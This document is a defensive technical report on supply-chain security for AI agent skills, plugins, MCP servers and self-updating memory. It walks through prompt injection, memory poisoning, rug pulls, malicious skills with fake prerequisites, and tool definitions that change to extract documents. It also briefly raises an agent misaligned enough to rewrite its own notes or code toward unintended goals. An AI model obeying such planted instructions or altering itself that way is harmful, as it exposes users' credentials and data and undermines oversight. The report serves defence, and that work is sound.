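# Integrity checks on component sources and self-updates in AI agents

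## What AI agents load and what they change in themselves

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, for example by opening files, running commands and sending messages. While they run, many agents can load add-ons that strangers wrote and published. They can also write notes, settings and sometimes program code that change how they behave later. Integrity checks are safeguards on these abilities. Some verify that an add-on is the copy its user approved, or that it came from its supposed author. Others examine what the add-on does, restrict what it can reach, or test an agent's change to itself before the change becomes permanent.

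Many add-ons are available for AI agents. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites at least 67,453 entries on ClawHub, a public registry (a catalogue from which users install add-ons), while two other sites list about 963,000 and 2.27 million. The sites probably collect entries in different ways, so the figures are useful only as orders of magnitude.

This report uses a small firm's invoice agent as an example throughout. The agent opens the PDF invoices that arrive by email, enters the amounts in the accounts and prepares payments for the bookkeeper to approve. It loads an add-on from a public registry to read PDFs. It also keeps notes on suppliers so that it does not have to work out every month which of them bill in euros.

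### The model and the harness

A model on its own turns text into text. It has no memory between calls, and it can request a tool call but cannot run it, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does the rest. It assembles the text the model receives (its context), runs the tool calls the model writes, and feeds the results back until the task ends. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness as everything except the model.

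This division determines where a check can work. The bookkeeper's request, the add-on's instructions and the supplier's invoice all reach the model as text in one context. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, describe a user who asks for a summary of an inbox where one email contains an order to forward all files to an outside address. The model cannot reliably determine whether the user's request or the email's order has authority over it.

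A safety rule written into the context has the same weakness. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, part of the manual for the coding agent Claude Code, warns that the model tries to follow standing instructions but may not comply strictly. For a firm block, it recommends settings and hooks (commands that the harness runs at fixed points), which apply regardless of what the model does.

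For this reason designers place most checks in the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes four layers in OpenAI's Codex: fixed rules about commands, hooks, a reviewer that approves or refuses requests, and a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a program can reach. The reviewer is another language model, so text can presumably mislead it too, but the sandbox does not depend on the reviewer's judgement.

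### How an agent loads a skill

A component is anything an agent loads that changes what it can do or how it behaves. The most common kind in the public registries is the skill, a folder of natural-language instructions for one type of task, often with scripts. A plugin is an installable bundle of skills, tool connections and settings. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools.

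Suppose the bookkeeper installs a PDF-reading skill, which adds a folder to her disk. The website for Agent Skills, an open format that Anthropic originally developed, describes three stages of using a skill. At startup, the agent loads only the skill's name and description. When an invoice arrives and the task matches the description, the agent loads the full instructions into its context from a file called SKILL.md. It then follows the instructions, which typically include a command with a placeholder, such as `python3 scripts/read_pdf.py <file>`. The model replaces the placeholder with the invoice's filename, and the harness runs the command and returns the output to the context.

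Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* that the command runs on the user's machine with the user's privileges. Much of the danger comes from this, because the script can open whatever the bookkeeper can open, including the payroll and the passwords in her browser. Nothing in the sequence above restricts it to PDFs.

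A skill can be dangerous without containing code. A sentence telling the model to run a command can have the same effect as a script, since the model writes the command and the harness runs it. Of the 48,682 skills that Li and colleagues collected from ClawHub in March 2026, 44.3% contained executable code and the rest were pure text.

Harm can also lie in the combination of text and code. Zhao and colleagues describe a presentation skill whose instructions require the agent to run a backup script after saving an edited file. The script uploads the file to a stranger's server. Neither the text nor the code looks suspicious by itself, because backups are routine and many honest tools upload files.

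### How an agent changes itself

A self-update is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own memory, skills, settings, code or weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets). Notes are the most ordinary case. Claude Code writes them by default, as plain text files in a folder with an index named MEMORY.md. At the start of every conversation, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever is less. The model decides what to save, and the user can read, edit or delete the notes.

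For example, the invoice agent might enter a discount wrongly and the bookkeeper might correct the entry. The agent would then add a line to its supplier notes saying that this supplier states prices before the 3% discount. Every later session would start with that line in the context.

Unlike an installed component, the note has no publisher or version number. There is also no approved copy to compare it with, because the file was meant to change. If the line came from text that an attacker had put in an invoice, the attacker's words now load with every session. Security researchers call this technique memory poisoning.

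Other self-updates change more basic parts of the agent. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) includes agents that retrain their own weights, build their own tools or redesign their own structure. Cloudflare offers developers an experimental agent that edits the code of its own harness, where most of the checks run.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. The widely used function SHA-256 converts a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single byte gives a completely different one. Finding a second file that matches a given hash by brute force would take around 2^256 attempts, too many to be feasible. Anyone who recorded the PDF skill's hash on the day it was approved can therefore recompute it later to check whether the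 files have changed, but the comparison reveals nothing else about them. For example, Koi (2026), a security company, published the hashes of two files from one family of password-stealing malware. They begin 1e6d4b05 and 0e52566c, and the digits don't show that the files are related or that either is dangerous.

A digital signature links a file to the holder of a key. The signer has two linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anybody may have. The signer computes the signature from the private key and the file's hash, and anyone with the public key, the file and the signature can verify that they belong together. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes, so a valid signature means that the holder of that key signed exactly these bytes. That holder may not be the person the user has in mind, because the user may have obtained the wrong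 public key or someone may have stolen the private one. One of Koi's malware files carried what Apple calls an ad-hoc signature, which seals the contents but involves no developer's key. Its identifier was a random string of letters.

### Who can cause harm

In the simplest case, a malicious publisher writes a harmful component and waits for people to install it. An attacker who takes over an honest publisher's account can do more harm with less effort, because the component already has users and a good reputation. Either attacker can also publish a harmless component, wait for approval and then change it, which is called a rug pull.

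A third attacker alters files on the user's own machine, such as the agent's settings, its notes or an installed skill, without touching the registry. Both malware and other skills can do this. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes skills that "quietly reprogram what an agent will do next time it wakes up".

An outsider who controls only a text that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or an invoice, can plant instructions in it. This is called indirect prompt injection. Li and colleagues tested it without any malicious components, by running a live agent on 200 skills in which their scanners had flagged unintentional flaws. The agent executed the planted command with 48.5% of the skills. In nearly all of these runs, the command took effect in the agent's own command line before the skill had started. It reached a flaw in the skill itself in only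 5.0%. Because the sample came from flagged skills, the rate does not describe the registry as a whole.

Finally, the agent itself may draw a wrong lesson from one odd invoice and apply it for months. It may also be misaligned, meaning it pursues a goal its developers and users did not intend, and its changes to its own notes or code may then serve that goal.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

The best-documented attack through skills was in early 2026 on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that had quickly become popular. Anyone with an account at least a week old on the code-sharing site GitHub could publish there. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by a Chinese antivirus company's response team, dates the first malicious skill to January 27. On January 31, seven attackers uploaded 386 malicious skills. Koi disclosed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc.

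The skills were presented as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, trading bots, YouTube summarizers, connectors for Google's office tools and automatic updaters. Some had names one typo away from ClawHub's own. Their documentation often ran to 500 lines or more and included a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install a helper program. The attack relied on a user or an agent following these instructions and needed no software flaw. On Windows, the helper program was a password-protected archive, which automated virus scanners cannot inspect. On macOS, the instructions gave a terminal command that downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer takes saved passwords, browser data, the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, chat logs, documents, and the SSH keys that give access to other machines.

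Counts of the malicious skills range from 22 to 1,184, mostly because the sources counted different things. Koi audited every skill on the registry and later repeated the audit. Antiy CERT went through the registry's history, including deleted packages. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a report from the security company Snyk, included only cases confirmed by hand and counted each skill once, however many versions it had. The academic audit *ClawdPwned* applied a general checklist of risks in language-model applications. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) used the strictest test, counting a skill only if its disguised install command led to the campaign's known server.

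| Source | Malicious | Examined |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 341, of which 335 in the campaign | 2,857 skills |
| Koi, February 16 | 824 | more than 10,700 skills |
| Antiy CERT, February 5 | 1,184 packages | the registry's history |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 76 | 3,984 skills |
| *ClawdPwned* | 49 "likely" | 2,556 skills |
| *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* | 22 with the campaign's payload | 137,470 skills |

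The total depends heavily on how copies are counted. A single account published 677 of the 1,184 packages Antiy CERT counted, and many of the skills on Koi's list have names that differ only by a random suffix. The figures for the first wave are closer. Antiy CERT attributes 354 of the January 31 uploads to that account, and *OpenClaw Skill Marketplace Emerges as Active Malware Vector* (Gooding, 2026) reports that VirusTotal traced 314 malicious skills to one publisher. The two figures probably describe much the same batch.

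The number of people the campaign harmed is harder to determine. Antiy CERT found 60 packages still online with a total of 14,285 downloads, but according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the attackers inflated download counts to raise their skills' rankings.

ClawHub removed most of the skills and added automatic scanning. But in May 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found new skills there with the same fake prerequisites. Koi's February update had already listed PDF tools, which the invoice agent might load, among the campaign's new disguises.

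### The questions the guards answer

A hash check would have passed a ClawHavoc skill without complaint, since its users received exactly the files that the attacker had published. It answers one question, and an agent's owner has at least five. For the invoice agent they are:

- Is it the same? The PDF skill that the harness loads today should match the copy that the bookkeeper approved, byte for byte.
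- Who made it? A signature can tie the skill to a key, and some further evidence has to tie the key to a person or a firm. The ClawHavoc publishers could have signed everything they uploaded.
- What does it do? Somebody or something has to examine the instructions and the scripts together, or the backup step in the presentation skill will look innocent.
- What may it do? A PDF reader needs the folder of invoices. It has no use for browser passwords, and a limit that keeps it away from them still holds when the bookkeeper has misjudged the publisher.
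- Should the agent keep this change? A new line in the supplier notes may record a real discount, or it may be a stranger's bank account number.

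## Checking that a component is the one that was approved

Integrity in the narrow sense means that the bytes a program loads are the same bytes that somebody approved. The usual check is pinning, in which whoever approves a component records its hash, called the pin, and the harness compares every later copy with that record. This detects changes made after approval but not problems that the approver missed.

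### From a folder to a pin

Pinning the invoice agent's PDF skill starts with putting the skill into a standard form, because the same skill can exist as different bytes. Git, which most developers use to store and share versions of their code, can change the invisible characters at the ends of lines when it copies files to a Windows computer. Tool definitions have a similar problem because they are sent as JSON, a text format in which the order of the fields has no meaning. For example, `{"a":1,"b":2}` and `{"b":2,"a":1}` hold the same data but have different hashes. The specification RFC 8785 prescribes one order and one spacing, so that two programs hashing the same definition get the same result.

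The hash has to cover the whole folder. If it covered only SKILL.md, an attacker could leave the instructions alone and rewrite the script that they tell the agent to run. A common method is to sort the files by path, hash each one, and then hash the list:

H = SHA-256(path₁ ‖ h₁ ‖ path₂ ‖ h₂ ‖ …)

Here hᵢ is the hash of file i, and ‖ means joining end to end. The list must also mark where each path ends, since "pay" + "roll" and "payr" + "oll" join to the same string. A symbolic link is a file that only points to another file. If a link leads out of the folder, its target can change while H stays the same, so the safest rule is to refuse such links.

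Git similarly computes the name of each snapshot of a project, called a commit, from the files in it, and plugin marketplaces use that name as a pin. GitHub's plugin manual for the command-line version of its Copilot agent describes an optional field for the name, which must include all 40 digits. Developers often shorten the name to seven digits, but an attacker could match seven digits after about 268 million attempts, which a computer can make quickly.

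A 40-digit hexadecimal pin is a 160-bit hash from SHA-1, an older hash function that is weaker than SHA-256. The difference matters most when the publisher is the attacker, because a malicious publisher writes both the harmless copy for the reviewer and the harmful copy for later, and so needs only some pair of files with the same hash. For an n-bit hash, brute force finds a pair after about 2^(n/2) attempts, which is 2^128 for SHA-256 and 2^80 for SHA-1. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI found a pair for SHA-1 with only about 2^63 computations and published two different PDFs with the same hash. Git now detects files built with that technique. The 40-digit pin is still usable, but SHA-256 is the better choice for a new design.

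The pin has to be stored somewhere the component cannot write. The PDF skill's script runs with the bookkeeper's privileges, so it could replace a list of hashes in her home folder as easily as its own files. A location that only an administrator can change is better.

Finally, the harness recomputes the hash when it loads the skill and stops if the two values differ. A warning would be less effective because an agent may run with nobody there to read it, for example when it processes invoices overnight.

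### Between the check and the use

Files can change after the harness has checked them. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use, and skills are especially exposed to it because agents load them in stages. If the harness checks a skill's folder only at startup, hours later it may run a script that another program has since changed.

The fix is simple for the instructions. The harness reads the file once, hashes those bytes, and passes the same bytes to the model. Scripts are harder because the Python interpreter opens the file itself, after the check. For these, the harness can copy the checked folder to a place where ordinary programs cannot write, and run the script from there.

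Some skills write to their own folder, which changes its hash. A PDF reader that saves a log next to its script will fail the check on its second use. It is safer to give the skill a separate folder for its output and hash everything in the original one than to exclude certain files from the hash, which can leave code unchecked. Python, for example, keeps compiled copies of program modules in a cache folder and may run those instead of the source files.

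### The argument for pinning

The argument for pinning is that a reviewer judged a copy of the component safe, the harness loads exactly that copy, and a component's behavior depends only on its bytes, so what runs today is as safe as what the reviewer examined. Each of these premises can fail while the others hold.

The reviewer's judgement is the most obvious weak point, since a ClawHavoc skill is still malware when pinned. The reviewer may also not have seen the same text that the model receives. Many websites display SKILL.md as a formatted page, which hides comments in the file, but the harness normally passes the raw text to the model. Anyone who approves a skill should therefore read the raw file.

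A pinned skill also keeps any accidental security flaw until somebody approves a repaired version, so the owner has to keep reviewing updates. This takes little work for one PDF skill, which has no reason to change often. But a firm with fifty plugins that each change weekly would have fifty updates to review every week, and the person in charge would probably start approving them unread.

It also matters who approved the component. In a plugin marketplace, the operator maintains the catalogue that contains the pin and can change the pin to a newer commit. According to GitHub, Copilot updates plugins from its built-in marketplace at the start of each session, and users can turn on the same behaviour for marketplaces they add. A pin in the catalogue therefore protects users from a plugin author who changes code without the operator's knowledge, but not from an operator who approves a bad update.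 Users who want the final decision have to turn off automatic updates or keep their own pins.

Many plugins are not pinned to a specific version. Red Hat (2026) warned that reinstalling a Claude Code plugin fetches whatever is on the project's default branch (its main line of development) at that moment. A malicious commit on that branch reaches everyone who installs the plugin until it is removed. Pins are available, but someone has to add them to the catalogue.

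### Plugin4Shell

Until the summer of 2026, four of the most widely used coding agents did not check that a component matched its pinned commit. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit from Git and installed whatever Git returned. The security company AIR found the fault in May, told the vendors in June and published it on September 17. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes it as a single design error in all four products.

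The error was assuming that Git had supplied the commit the agent requested. Git accepts several kinds of name in a request, and it sometimes resolves a request for a particular commit to something else. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository (where its code is stored) could cause this. The agent would then install different code and report a clean installation at the pinned commit.

Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the fix takes one line. After fetching the code, the agent checks which commit is in the folder and stops unless it matches the pinned commit. This is the recompute-and-refuse step of the ordinary procedure, and only the agent can perform it reliably, because only the agent has the files it is about to run.

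Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on September 27:

| Agent | Vendor's response | Status on September 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed its fix to AIR on June 17 | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI added the missing check, and AIR verified it on August 12 | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix by the time of AIR's report | No fix in the public list of changes |
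| Gemini CLI | Google told AIR on August 4 that it would not patch the program | Unfixed; Google is retiring it for most users |

The fixes were easy to overlook. OpenAI's list of changes includes the new check, but the nine notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 cover other matters, such as scrolling and dropped connections. As of mid-September, none of the vendors had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, which companies use to track known vulnerabilities. A firm that relies on advisories and CVE lists to decide when to update would have had no prompt to install either fix. In October, GitHub's manual still described pinned installations as "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves", which is true only if Copilot checks what it receives. For users of an unfixed agent, Digital Matters recommends controlling who may add plugin sources and knowing which repositories the pins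 point to.

AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because an agent that updates its plugins automatically would install the attacker's code without anyone doing anything. The headline of its report refers to millions of affected agents, but an attacker had to control the repository of a plugin that the victim already used. AIR also writes that a marketplace could block the main form of the attack by accepting only hosts that refuse it, which in effect means GitHub. If so, plugins stored on GitHub were exposed only through the variant in Gemini CLI, and the number of people at real risk was probably far below the number who use the four products. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and reports that customers of both were unaffected, but the flaw is not in doubt because Anthropic and OpenAI both repaired it.

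### Instructions outside the component

A harness can carry out every step correctly and still load a skill whose behaviour has changed since the review. AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a skill it had built as a test. The skill contained no malicious code but directed agents to a web address for further instructions. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and Nvidia's, marked the skill as safe. AIR published the skill in a popular marketplace, promoted it with an Instagram advertisement, and changed the page at that address after the scans.

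The skill itself didn't have to change, so its hash would have matched the pin at every load. The new instructions were deliberately harmless and collected only the user's email address. AIR says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, but this is the company's own count and it supports the case for products that AIR sells. AIR also wrote in its September report that it had "seized control" of these agents, which goes further than the test did. Collecting an address suggests that an agent followed the changed page, but it doesn't show how many of the 26,000 would have followed an instruction to send passwords. Some models would have refused, and some harnesses would have blocked it. The test did establish, regardless of the exact count, that pinning a skill doesn't stop its linked pages from changing.

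Besides links, a component's behaviour can depend on other things outside its folder. The PDF skill's script might download the newest version of a PDF library each time it runs, or send difficult pages to a text-recognition service on someone else's server. Red Hat describes how trust spreads along a chain in which a skill invokes a command, the command calls a script and the script contacts an MCP server, although the user agreed only to the installation. The model is also outside the folder, so the same instructions may lead to different actions if the provider replaces it with a newer one.

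The pin can cover some of these dependencies. The publisher can copy a linked page into the skill's folder, where the hash covers it. Package managers, the programs that install libraries, can record the exact version and hash of each library in a lock file and reject anything else. If a page must stay on the web, the skill can state the hash that the harness should expect, but then even a legitimate correction to the page will stop the skill until somebody approves the change. This method can't cover a remote service, because the user receives only its answers, not its code. It can't cover the invoices either, because each one is supposed to be new.

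### Tool definitions that change after approval

An MCP server sends its tool definitions to the agent when the two connect, and it can send different ones the next day. The publisher can therefore change the text the model reads even if the user installs nothing new, which makes rug pulls easy. A careful client (the part of the harness that talks to the server) would pin each definition and ask the user to approve it again if it changes.

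In August 2025, the security company Check Point disclosed a flaw, which it called MCPoison, in how Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, handled approval of MCP servers. A project could include a settings file that listed MCP servers and the command that started each one. Cursor asked the user to approve a server once and afterwards recognised it by its name. A colleague with access to the shared project could therefore keep the name and replace the command, and Cursor would run the new command whenever the user opened the project. Cursor had already fixed the flaw in July with version 1.3, which asks for approval again after any change to the entry.

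A hash would have prevented this attack only if it had covered the command. Similarly, a hash of the text in an approval window, often the tool's name and description, detects changes only to that text. The model also receives the name and description of every input that the tool accepts. Suppose the bookkeeper approves a tool with the description "Reads a PDF invoice". The publisher later adds a required input called `context` and, in its description, asks for the text of the other documents in the conversation. The description she saw and its hash are unchanged, but the model will now try to supply the other documents. The table shows which changes a client would detect, depending on what it hashes.

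| Change after approval | Description only | Whole definition | Definition, start command and local program |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording in the description | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New input that asks for more data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Different start command | No | No | Yes |
| New code in a server on the user's machine | No | No | Yes |
| New code in a remote server | No | No | No |

In the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol, a server can notify the client that its list of tools has changed, and the client can then fetch the list again. A malicious server can choose not to send this notice. The revision defines no hash, signature or version number for individual tool definitions, so to detect changes itself, a client has to store the old definitions and compare them with the new ones.

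In 2025, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed adding the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) to the protocol. Under ETDI, the provider signs each definition together with a version number and the permissions the tool needs. The client verifies the signature, remembers what the user approved, and asks for approval again when the definition changes. An outsider who alters the definition on its way to the user cannot produce a valid signature, but the provider could sign altered text under the old version number, so the client still needs its own hash of the approved definition. ETDI also does not address the problem in the last row of the table, since a remote server can keep a signed definition word for word and start copying every invoice it receives.

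### SIGIL: tying the audit to the load

Most marketplaces review a skill before agents load it, but nothing ensures that the loaded copy is the one that was reviewed. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents SIGIL, a system designed to close this gap with a group of auditors, a registry in which nobody can alter an entry unnoticed, and a loader through which every skill must pass.

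A developer submits a skill, and SIGIL gives it an identifier computed from its content:

skill_id = H(content ‖ developer ‖ previous version ‖ timestamp)

Changing the content changes the identifier, so an updated skill counts as a new submission and needs a new audit. The approved version stays available in the meantime. At least five auditors examine each submission, using methods they choose themselves, and vote on it. SIGIL weights each vote by the auditor's reputation, a score from 0 to 1,000 that rises with good judgements and falls with bad ones. It approves the skill if "safe" votes hold at least 60% of the total weight. For example, if two auditors with reputations of 700 and 600 vote "safe" and three with 300, 200 and 200 vote "unsafe", the "safe" votes hold 1,300 of 2,000, or 65%, and the skill passes even though three of the five auditors rejected it.

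At run time, the loader looks up the skill in the registry, verifies its content, compares the permissions it requests with those the user has granted, and only then places it in the context. The model may choose which skill to load, but it doesn't control whether these checks run, so text in the context cannot make it skip them. Developers can also keep a private skill on their own machine and register only its hash. The loader then hashes the local file at every load and stops if the result differs from the registered hash.

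It is less clear whether the loader must check skills that the registry stores as readable text. Shen and colleagues write that these skills need no further cryptographic step in the loader, because the content determines the identifier, but their timing measurements include an integrity check for them. The check is necessary if the text travels through any server that the user does not control, because, as Plugin4Shell showed, an identifier derived from the content gives no protection unless someone recomputes it.

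Shen and colleagues tested SIGIL on 1,079 real skills, 779 they had labelled malicious and 300 they had labelled harmless, and on altered copies of some of the harmless ones.

| Attack | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, open or disguised, at submission | 93 malicious skills | 97.6% accuracy |
| Rug pull | 250 altered versions of 50 clean skills, submitted as updates | Auditing rejected 95.1% |
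| Tampering on the user's machine | The same 250 altered versions | The loader blocked all of them |
| Harm from combined skills | 33 malicious skills | 90.2% mitigated |
| Colluding auditors | Simulation with 20 auditors over 100 rounds | Accuracy held with up to 40% malicious |

Any hash check should block all 250 tampered copies, so this result confirms that the program works as designed. The 95.1% for rug pulls measures how well the audit catches harmful updates. A publisher cannot silently replace an approved skill, but about one in twenty of the harmful updates passed the audit, and the loader would then have protected them like any other approved skill.

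The audit figures also have weaknesses. The 97.6% is the same as the accuracy on the whole collection, where six automatic methods had one equal vote each. Shen and colleagues caution that this does not estimate the accuracy of a real committee, whose members would choose their own methods. They also used scanners to find candidates for the "malicious" label, which may have inflated the results because some of the methods under test are scanners. The figure for combined skills doesn't match the text, which mentions one missed case. One miss in 33 would give 97.0%.

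Loading a skill took between 51.7 and 157.6 milliseconds on average, depending on which of four databases or blockchains held the registry. Almost all of that time was spent fetching the record from the registry. The loader's own work took less than half a millisecond for a typical skill of about 13 kilobytes. A harness that keeps its pins locally would avoid most of the delay, so speed is a poor reason to check only at installation.

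SIGIL's guarantees depend on honest auditors holding most of the reputation. Newcomers start with a score of 100 so that an attacker cannot take over by registering many accounts. In a simulation with 40% malicious auditors, 0.84% of malicious skills gained approval under this rule, compared with 7.89% when newcomers started with 400. Even an honest committee would have to decide how to handle links. If it approved AIR's test skill, the registry would preserve the link's address, but the page at that address could still change.

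The other main assumption is that no attacker can replace the loader. Shen and colleagues place the loader with the company that provides the AI service, where malware on the bookkeeper's computer cannot reach it. But many agents run on the user's own machine, where the loader would be part of the harness. A program that can rewrite the PDF skill can often also rewrite the harness and remove the check. The loader must then be protected by something the program cannot change, such as an operating system that runs only software with a valid signature.

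## Checking where a component came from

A pin shows whether a component has changed since somebody approved it. It doesn't help when the bookkeeper first installs her PDF skill, because there is no approved copy yet, or when a new version arrives, because it is supposed to differ from the old one. In both cases she needs evidence about the source.

Authenticity means that a component comes from the publisher it names. Provenance is a signed record of who built it, from which source code and by which process. Both are separate from integrity, and neither makes a component safe. If an attacker steals a publisher's key and signs a password stealer with it, every copy will be intact and every signature will verify. A password stealer that the publisher wrote and signed would pass the same checks, and it would also be authentic.

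### From a key to a trusted signature

Traditionally, a publisher keeps one private key for years and signs every release with it. Users learn whose key it is from a certificate, a signed statement linking a public key to a name. A chain of further certificates leads back to one that the verifier accepts without proof, called the trust anchor. An attacker who can replace the trust anchor on a user's machine can make that machine accept anything the attacker signs.

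A long-lived key is risky because anyone who copies it can sign components until somebody notices. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source projects, removes the need to store one. The publisher, or the server that builds the software, proves its identity through an existing account, such as one on GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key and expires after about ten minutes. The signing program signs the component and discards the key. Users check for an expected identity, such as a particular GitHub project, instead of an expected key.

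The certificate has expired by the time a user verifies the signature, so the user needs evidence that the signing took place within those ten minutes. Sigstore's public transparency log can supply it. The log's operator can add entries, but outsiders can detect any other change. The log combines the hashes of all its entries in a tree with a single hash at the top. Proving that an entry is in a log of n entries takes about log₂ n hashes. For a billion entries, that is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes with SHA-256, so the publisher can easily attach the proof to the signature.

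The log makes a thief's signature public but does not stop the thief from signing. The real publisher can find the signature if someone checks the log.

A publisher who discovers that its signing key was stolen can revoke the certificate, but verifiers must learn of the revocation in time. If a verifier accepts signatures when it cannot reach the revocation list, an attacker can get around revocation by blocking the connection. If it refuses them, every network fault stops the agent. Revocation does little for certificates that last only ten minutes, because they have usually expired before anyone notices a theft. Users then have to reject the bad releases or stop accepting the identity that signed them.

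### NVIDIA's signed skills

NVIDIA signs skills in the OpenSSF Model Signing format, which the Open Source Security Foundation developed for model weights. Like skills, weights come as folders of many files. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the signature covers every file in the skill's folder, including the instructions, scripts and reference files, except `skill.oms.sig`, which holds the signature itself.

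To verify a skill, the user needs the skill's folder, the signature file and NVIDIA's certificate, which is the trust anchor. The verification program recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and confirms that the signature traces back to the certificate. In its strict form, the check also fails if anyone has added a file since the signing.

Users download the certificate from the GitHub repository that holds NVIDIA's skills. If the bookkeeper fetches a skill and the certificate together every time, an attacker who controls the repository can replace both, and the check will pass. It is safer to get the certificate once, compare it with a copy from another source, and keep it. NVIDIA's instructions don't include a step for checking revocation.

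The harness also has to refuse skills that arrive without a signature. Otherwise an attacker can change the skill and simply delete `skill.oms.sig`.

The `--ignore-unsigned-files` option makes the verifier accept extra files in the folder, which is convenient for a skill that saves logs there. But an added file can change what the signed files do. Suppose the signed script `read_pdf.py` uses Python's standard `csv` module to write out the invoice amounts. Python normally looks for modules in the script's own folder first, so an attacker who puts a file named `csv.py` there can run their own code. The check still passes because the signed files are unchanged.

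Criminals have used a similar trick on Windows. In the TrojanPony campaign, which AIR disclosed in November 2026, attackers used 487 GitHub repositories to spread working imitations of popular coding skills. Each fake contained the genuine, signed updater of the text editor Notepad++ next to a malicious library (Faisal, 2026, *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills*). The updater loaded the library, which installed a program that steals credentials. The updater's signature was valid but covered only that file.

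In NVIDIA's procedure, signing comes after a scan and a review of the complete folder, and the company states that "Signing does not prove a skill is safe."

### Build provenance and Mini Shai-Hulud

Many publishers use a build server to turn their source code into the package that users install. The server follows a list of commands called a workflow. An intruder on the server can add code that isn't in the source, so a reviewer who reads only the source will miss it.

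SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open specification, defines levels of protection against tampering. At build level 1, a provenance record states how the package was built, but it may be easy to forge. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and prevent build commands from accessing the signing secrets.

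A valid provenance record is useful only if the verifier compares it with the expected source. A package that imitates the PDF skill could have a valid record from a stranger's repository, so the verifier needs a rule stating which repository, workflow and branch the package should come from.

Some registries check where a package came from before they accept it. Under trusted publishing, npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, accepts a release only from the workflow that the package's owner has authorised (GitHub, 2025). The build service gives the workflow an identity token, which npm exchanges for a short-lived, tightly scoped publishing credential (Datadog Security Labs). The owner no longer has to store a password that could be stolen.

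In May 2026, attackers defeated this arrangement at TanStack, a group of widely used JavaScript libraries, in a campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions within six minutes. They exploited an unsafe workflow that ran when outsiders proposed changes, and planted code in a cache of files that builds reuse. When the real release workflow ran, their code read the identity token from the server's memory and published directly to npm.

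The malicious packages carried valid provenance. According to SLSA (2026), the records listed the correct repository, workflow and branch or tag, so a user who checked every field against the expected value would have found nothing wrong. StepSecurity, a security company quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, put the records at build level 3. This rating is hard to reconcile with the definition of level 3, because code running inside the build obtained the means to sign. Even a proper level 3 build will package any malicious code that reaches it from a poisoned cache.

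Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the victims. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intruders had reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

Attackers then published malicious npm packages under Red Hat's name, again with valid provenance. Proulx (2026) traced the problem to npm's rule, which named a workflow file but accepted it from any branch. The attackers used a throwaway branch and never touched the protected main branch. This time the provenance included a sign of the attack, the throwaway branch, but nobody checked for it. A rule that accepted only the main branch would have stopped the Red Hat packages but not TanStack's, whose records were correct.

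### Names that change hands

Many checks identify a publisher by name, but names can pass to other people. When a developer renames a GitHub account, GitHub redirects the old repository addresses to the new ones. But a stranger may be able to register the old account name and create a repository with the same name as the original, and the old address then leads to the stranger's code. GitHub prevents this only for repositories that have had enough downloads.

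Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, looked for such repositories behind Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, two sites that list skills but whose command-line tools fetch them from GitHub. The researchers registered the abandoned account names and entered the old repository names, without creating the repositories, to see whether GitHub would allow them. They found seven repositories open to takeover, and 121 listed skills led to them. Most of the skills had few users, with a median of 25 downloads and a maximum of 2,032 on Skills.sh. The full number of vulnerable repositories is probably higher, because the researchers had to register each account by hand and so tested only repositories with at least five stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). They kept the account names to prevent anyone else from using them.

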